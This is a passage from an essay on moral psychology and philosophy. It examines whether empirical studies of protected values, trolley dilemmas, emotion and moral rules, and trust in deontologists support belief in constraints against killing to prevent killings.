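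Rules have a similar structure, because the promises a child breaks are a subset of all broken promises. If the rule required her to minimize broken promises overall, adults should sometimes scold her for failing to stop others from breaking theirs. A child who hears complaints only about her own broken promises has good evidence for the narrower rule against breaking them. She can also learn wider rules if she hears other kinds of complaint. May points out that people often wrong each other by omission, as when they leave debts unpaid or forget a birthday.

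This is a good answer to the claim that people believe in constraints because they are confused. But it only shows that children correctly work out which rule the adults around them apply. As May says, what parents or society treat as a violation isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics, and a child in a society with terrible rules could learn them just as rationally.

The experiments also don't test the paradox itself, because participants only sort cases into violations and non-violations, without saying whether one violation is justified to prevent more. Someone can believe that only acts break the rule against lying and still think it right to tell one lie to prevent five.

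### Values that people refuse to trade

Researchers who study protected values come closer to asking people whether they accept a constraint. A protected value is one that a person refuses to trade for anything else. Researchers might ask participants about causing the extinction of a fish species. Participants can say that they don't object, that it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or that it is unacceptable however great the benefits. Anyone who gives the third answer has a protected value, which sounds a lot like an absolute constraint.

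Ritov and Baron's *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) reports three experiments in which people with protected values were especially likely to prefer harm caused by inaction to harm caused by action. In two of the experiments, these people also tended to care less about the number of harmful acts. This second finding bears more directly on the paradox, since a believer in constraints refuses to reduce the number of violations by committing one. But the tendency was weak, and a person might instead care little about the number because she thinks one violation is already as bad as can be, whoever commits it.

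It is also unclear whether protected values are mainly about acts. In *Chapter 4 Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, Baron and Ritov replicated the link between protected values and a preference for omissions. They argue that people rarely have protected values against omissions, because a duty never to let something happen could create infinite obligations. Tanner and Medin found nearly the opposite in *Protected Values* (2004), which used environmental scenarios. Their participants' protected values were more often associated with a duty to act than with a prohibition on acting. Someone who says that nothing could justify the extinction of a species may be expressing a duty to do whatever it takes to save species, rather than a constraint on action.

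Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, suspected that people's answers depended on how researchers asked the question. They gave 74 undergraduates three problems. In one, a dam threatens 20 species of fish, and opening it will save them but wipe out some species downstream. In another, a food convoy can go to a camp where it will save 1,000 people, but 100 people in another camp will die as a result. In the third, a logging company will give up 1,000 square miles of old forest in exchange for 100 square miles of a national park.

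Half the students answered in Ritov and Baron's format. For the dam, they said whether they would open it if two species would die, then named the largest loss they would accept. Someone who would accept the loss of 10 species to save 20 scored 0.5. The other half saw a list of possible losses (2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species) and said yes or no to each.

In the first format, students with more protected values accepted smaller losses, with a correlation of −0.57. In the second, they accepted larger losses, with a correlation of 0.38. The students who looked most rigid in the first format therefore looked most willing to weigh losses against gains in the second. Bartels and Medin suggest that the first format draws attention to whether one should do harm at all, while the second suggests that some trade is appropriate. They compare this to the sale of a family heirloom. The owner may be reluctant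 to sell it at any price, but if she does sell, she may insist on the best price she can get because she respects it.

This makes it risky to infer that people accept an absolute constraint because they say no benefit would be great enough. But the study was small, with 37 students answering in each format, and the difference was not reliable for the famine problem, the only one of the three about human lives.

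None of the problems has quite the same structure as the five-murderers case. In the dam problem, the dam threatens the fish, but nobody is breaking a rule against killing them. The logging problem is more similar, because the company will cut down trees whichever land it owns, but the person who agrees to the exchange doesn't cut down any herself.

### Judging two decisions side by side

Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, asked students to judge officials who had already chosen whether to kill some people to save others. In one story, 600 children will die of a disease unless they receive a vaccine that kills some children. Julie does not want to kill any children, so she does nothing and all 600 die. Rich calculates that the vaccine will kill 480 children, and he goes ahead with it.

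Forty-eight undergraduates read about one official at a time and rated their approval from 1 to 8. These were their average ratings across seven problems:

| Official's decision | Students without a protected value at stake | Students with one at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Does harm to prevent more | 5.39 | 4.30 |
| Does nothing | 4.17 | 4.07 |

People with a protected value were less happy with the official who did harm. But even they did not prefer the official who did nothing, though people who accept an absolute constraint would be expected to.

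About two months later, 32 of the students returned and judged both decisions on the same page. They now clearly preferred the official who acted, whether or not they had a protected value at stake. Bartels mentions an ice cream experiment in which comparison had a similar effect. People who saw only one serving would pay more for seven ounces in an overfilled small cup than for eight ounces in a large one, but people who saw both would pay more for the eight ounces.

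Students who approve of Rich in the vaccine case might still think that the protagonist in the five-murderers case should refrain from killing, because the cases differ in two ways. The 480 children whom the vaccine kills may be among the 600 who would otherwise die. If so, vaccination reduces the risk of death for each of the 600 from certainty to 80 percent, and many deontologists would approve of it for that reason. Rich also holds a public office that makes him responsible for all the children. In the five-murderers case, the bystander is safe until the protagonist kills him, and the protagonist holds no such office. A consequentialist would therefore be too quick to conclude from the vaccine case that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is like the size of the cup, which impresses us only until we see what is at stake.

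### Surveys of killing against deaths

Much larger studies have used trolley cases. Awad and colleagues collected answers in ten languages from 70,000 people in 42 countries, with at least 200 people from each country. Besides Switch and Footbridge, participants judged Loop, in which someone diverts the trolley toward a man whose body stops it. On average across countries, 72 percent supported diverting the trolley in Loop. In every country, support for Loop fell between support for the other two cases.

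Support fell by only nine points between Switch and Loop, and by another 21 between Loop and Footbridge. If people objected mainly to using someone as a means, the first drop should have been sharp. But many people find it hard to decide whether the death in Loop is intended, so a defender of the means principle can say that some participants didn't see it as using anyone.

Footbridge also differs from Loop in that someone has to push the large man with his own hands. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. They collected answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries but excluded 80.6 percent from the main analysis, often because the participants already knew about trolley problems. That left 1,569 people to compare trolley cases with and without personal force, meaning physical effort by the killer.

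Participants rated the killing from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). Personal force lowered the average rating by 0.59 in Western countries, 0.85 in Eastern countries and 1.10 in Southern countries. Bago and colleagues also tested whether personal force matters more when the victim's death is the means of rescue. They found strong evidence that it does in Western countries, but inconclusive evidence elsewhere. When they included people who already knew such dilemmas, the evidence was also strong in Southern countries.

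People seem to rank the cases in much the same order everywhere. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, Bago and colleagues found more support for the sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge in all 45 countries they studied. The level of support varies more. The review also mentions a study in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to favor saving the greater number, but *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such rescues among a horticultural population in Nicaragua.

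Awad and colleagues think that a universal order probably comes from basic features of human thought rather than from cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they give no evidence for this. The objection is reasonable, because every culture has rules about killing, and similar rules could produce the same order. Even if the order comes from human nature, it might be a bias we all have.

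In the 2020 survey of the profession, philosophers were also far less willing to sacrifice one person in Footbridge than in Switch. Most of them know the consequentialist arguments for pushing the large man, so ignorance of these arguments can't explain why so few would do it. But they have also spent years reading that pushing him is wrong, and some may have picked up that verdict when they learned the case.

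None of these surveys asked whether someone may kill to prevent other killings, so their results are consistent with both a utilitarianism of rights and a belief in constraints.

### Whether the numbers make a difference

Ordinary judgment responds to how many people are at risk. Bartels gave 71 undergraduates 14 dilemmas in which six people would die unless the participant harmed one person. He raised the number at risk to 20 in some versions and described the harm more vividly in others. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a firm choice to do the harm, the average was 0.45 for the standard versions. It rose to 0.54 when 20 people were at risk and fell to 0.37 when the description was vivid.

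One of Bartels's dilemmas happens to involve killing to prevent killings. Enemy soldiers are searching a house while six people, including you and a baby, hide in the cellar. The baby starts to cry, and unless you smother her, the soldiers will hear her and kill everyone. Smothering her would be a minimizing violation, since it replaces six killings by the soldiers with one by you. But the baby would die either way, and you would be saving yourself as well as the others. A test for a constraint would have to remove both features.

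Engelmann and Waldmann, in *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, varied the numbers more widely. Their 432 participants read about an official whose decision killed ten people, animals or plants as a side effect and helped 1, 5, 20 or 100 others. In one version, she redirects a river to a village in a drought, and ten people in another village die of thirst. Participants thought the decision was more justified when it helped a larger number, and much more justified when it saved lives than when it improved them.

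The number of lives saved had a fairly small effect on people's judgments. Among the decisions that saved lives, people reliably judged saving one to be less justified than saving 20 or 100, but they did not reliably distinguish between saving five and saving 100. If people simply added up deaths, we would expect them to, because saving five meant a net loss of five lives, while saving 100 meant a net gain of 90.

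People are far more willing to accept killing when the stakes are enormous. As Bartels recounts, Nichols and Mallon told participants that a virus would kill billions of people unless someone pushed a man to his death. Sixty-eight percent said that pushing him would violate a moral rule, but only 24 percent said that it would be wrong, all things considered. Many of these people seem to agree with threshold deontologists that a rule can still apply when we ought to break it. But a consequentialist who treats moral rules as rules of thumb could give the same two answers, so these figures don't show which view people hold.

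Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, argue that the usual choice between certainly killing one person and certainly saving five has oversimplified our picture of ordinary morality. They recommend studying how people respond to ratios, risks and comparisons. This would also help in studying constraints, since someone who would kill to prevent a hundred murders but not five is neither an absolutist nor a utilitarian of rights.

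### Greene's argument from emotion

Some consequentialists doubt that we should trust the survey respondents' judgment about pushing the large man. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, has tried to show where this judgment comes from. In 2001, he and his colleagues scanned the brains of people considering moral dilemmas. Areas associated with emotion were more active when a dilemma involved harming someone up close, as in Footbridge, while areas associated with working memory were more active when the harm took place at a distance, as in Switch.

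Greene concluded that people have an immediate emotional reaction against harming someone up close, and that those who approve of such harm have overridden this reaction by thinking. Bartels describes later evidence that fits this account. People who approved of up-close harm took longer to answer, especially when they were doing another mental task at the same time. Valdesolo and DeSteno found that putting people in a good mood made them more willing to push.

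Greene's case against trusting the refusal to push goes roughly like this:

1. People refuse to push the large man mainly because they have an emotional reaction to killing someone up close.
2. It makes no moral difference whether a killing happens up close or at a distance.
3. So the refusal comes from a reaction to something morally irrelevant.
4. We should therefore give it little weight as evidence about what is right.

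If the judgments that support constraints all come from this reaction, the case for constraints is much weaker than it looks. Philosophers call this a debunking argument because it attributes a belief to a cause unrelated to whether the belief is true.

The second step is a moral claim that brain scans can't establish, but it is hard to deny, since nobody thinks better of a murderer for using a remote control. The first step is more doubtful. Bago and colleagues confirmed that personal force affects judgments, but it lowered ratings by only about a point on a nine-point scale. Their Western participants also reacted to it more strongly when the victim's death was the means of rescue, a feature many deontologists think important.

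The argument also has limited force against a constraint on killing to prevent killings. In Setiya's version of the five-murderers case, the protagonist only has to press a button. If people think this is wrong too, their judgment can't depend on a dislike of pushing. Greene could still say that people imagine the killing as violent, or that some other emotion is responsible. He would then have to show that this emotion also responds to something irrelevant. Horror at the thought of killing an innocent person, for example, may be entirely appropriate.

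### Explaining the refusal by rules

Other psychologists accept that emotion plays a part but think Greene left out moral rules. For example, parents who have their son circumcised cause him up-close, personal harm, yet people in cultures without a rule against circumcision don't generally think it wrong. So an aversion to personal harm isn't enough to make people condemn an act.

Nichols and Mallon, in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, tested this idea with dilemmas that had very little emotional force, such as whether a child may break one teacup to save several others. In two experiments, people still distinguished between versions resembling Switch and those resembling Footbridge, so it seems that people can draw this distinction by applying a rule, even without strong feelings. Nichols and Mallon think feelings matter at a later stage, because people are less willing to excuse a violation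 when they have strong feelings about what the rule forbids.

Bartels found some support for both explanations. He asked participants how strongly they agreed with principles such as never harming another person, and those who agreed more were less willing to do harm in the 14 dilemmas (a correlation of −0.32). Participants who relied more on deliberation than on intuition were more willing to do harm (0.39). These correlations leave much of the variation in willingness unexplained, and they don't show causation. Someone who feels sick at the thought of smothering a baby may agree with a principle against harm because of that feeling.

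Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell offer another rule-based account, which they call deontological coherence. They think people weigh duties and rights along with expected results, and adjust all of these until they fit together. On this account, someone who refuses to push the large man might be reasoning about his right to life much as she reasons about everything else.

People who follow a rule when they refuse to kill one person to prevent five killings aren't necessarily right, since the rule may be bad. But their refusal is harder to dismiss as a mere reflex. If Nichols is right, people learn rules by the same kind of reasoning that they use in other areas of life, and can revise them when they get new evidence. May thinks that people can also revise them without any instruction. Many Americans, for example, came to accept gay people after learning that a daughter or friend they already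 loved was gay, and seeing that they couldn't consistently condemn other gay people.

Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, show how experience can change whether people follow moral rules. The preprint, *Consequentialist Learning Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules versus Cost-Benefit Reasoning*, describes four experiments with 2,328 participants, who faced 13 realistic dilemmas one after another. In each dilemma, a moral rule favored one choice and a cost–benefit calculation favored the other. After each decision, participants saw its outcome.

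Participants gradually moved toward whichever way of deciding produced better results. Many learned a general lesson about whether to trust rules or calculation, and this affected their later donations and moral convictions. So people may be attached to rules partly because following rules has worked out well for them.

This would give the protagonist good reason to distrust a clever plan to save lives by killing someone, but much less reason to refuse when he is certain the plan will work, as he is in the five-murderers case. A consequentialist could say that people who refuse even then are carrying over a habit from ordinary life, where such plans usually go wrong. A deontologist can answer that the same participants also learned to rely on calculation when it worked, so by this standard their consequentialist convictions are no more secure.

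### Whom people trust

Refusing to sacrifice someone may also make a good impression. Jim Everett and colleagues told participants how other people had answered moral dilemmas, then measured how much the participants trusted those people. According to *The costs of being consequentialist*, a follow-up by Everett's group, people who refused to sacrifice one person for several seemed more moral and trustworthy. Participants also gave them more money in a trust game, in which one player gives money to another and hopes to get some of it back.

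If people prefer friends and business partners who would never kill an innocent person for the greater good, it is an advantage to be such a person, or at least to sound like one. This might help explain why so many people accept constraints. Consistent with this idea, Awad and colleagues found that in all three trolley cases, fewer people endorsed the sacrifice in countries where friends are hard to replace and people therefore have more to lose by alienating them. The correlation was 0.64 for Footbridge and 0.67 for Switch. It remained after they controlled for wealth, religion and individualism, but a correlation between countries can't show that fear of losing friends causes anyone's moral views.

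Later research makes the effect look less general. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, point out that even in the original studies, when a wounded soldier asked to be killed to spare him from torture, people preferred someone who would do it. In their own pilot study with 272 people, participants trusted those who refused to push the large man more than those who would push him. But they put more trust in those who would flood a small town to save a larger one than in those who would not.

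For their main study, Bostyn and colleagues recruited 1,400 North Americans and kept 930 after excluding many who failed a confusing comprehension question. Each participant played eight games with supposed partners. In each game, participants saw the partner's answer to a dilemma and decided how many of their ten credits to give to the partner, who would receive three times that amount. The researchers varied whether the harm in the dilemma was fatal, how many people it would save, and three other features. These made some difference, but the participants' own views mattered much more. Participants favored partners who agreed with them about whether to cause the harm to save others.

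That weakens the explanation. If people mostly trust those who agree with them, refusing to sacrifice anyone wins trust mainly where many people already think such sacrifices are wrong. Trust might then help sustain a belief in constraints, but we would still need to know why the belief became common.

It is also doubtful that people who refuse deserve the extra trust. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (2018) used a variant of Footbridge and had participants play both roles in a trust game, to compare how much others trusted them with how much they gave back. People who refused the sacrifice seemed more trustworthy than people who accepted it, but they did not give back more.

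A defender of constraints might fairly object that returning money is the wrong test. Preston-Roedder's account of civic trust is about whether we can be around strangers without fearing what they might do to us, and a man who keeps all the money in a game may still never push us off a bridge. But even if people who refuse to kill were more trustworthy in every way, this would only give us a reason to want them as neighbors. It would not explain why the protagonist should let the five victims die, especially if nobody would ever find out what he had done.
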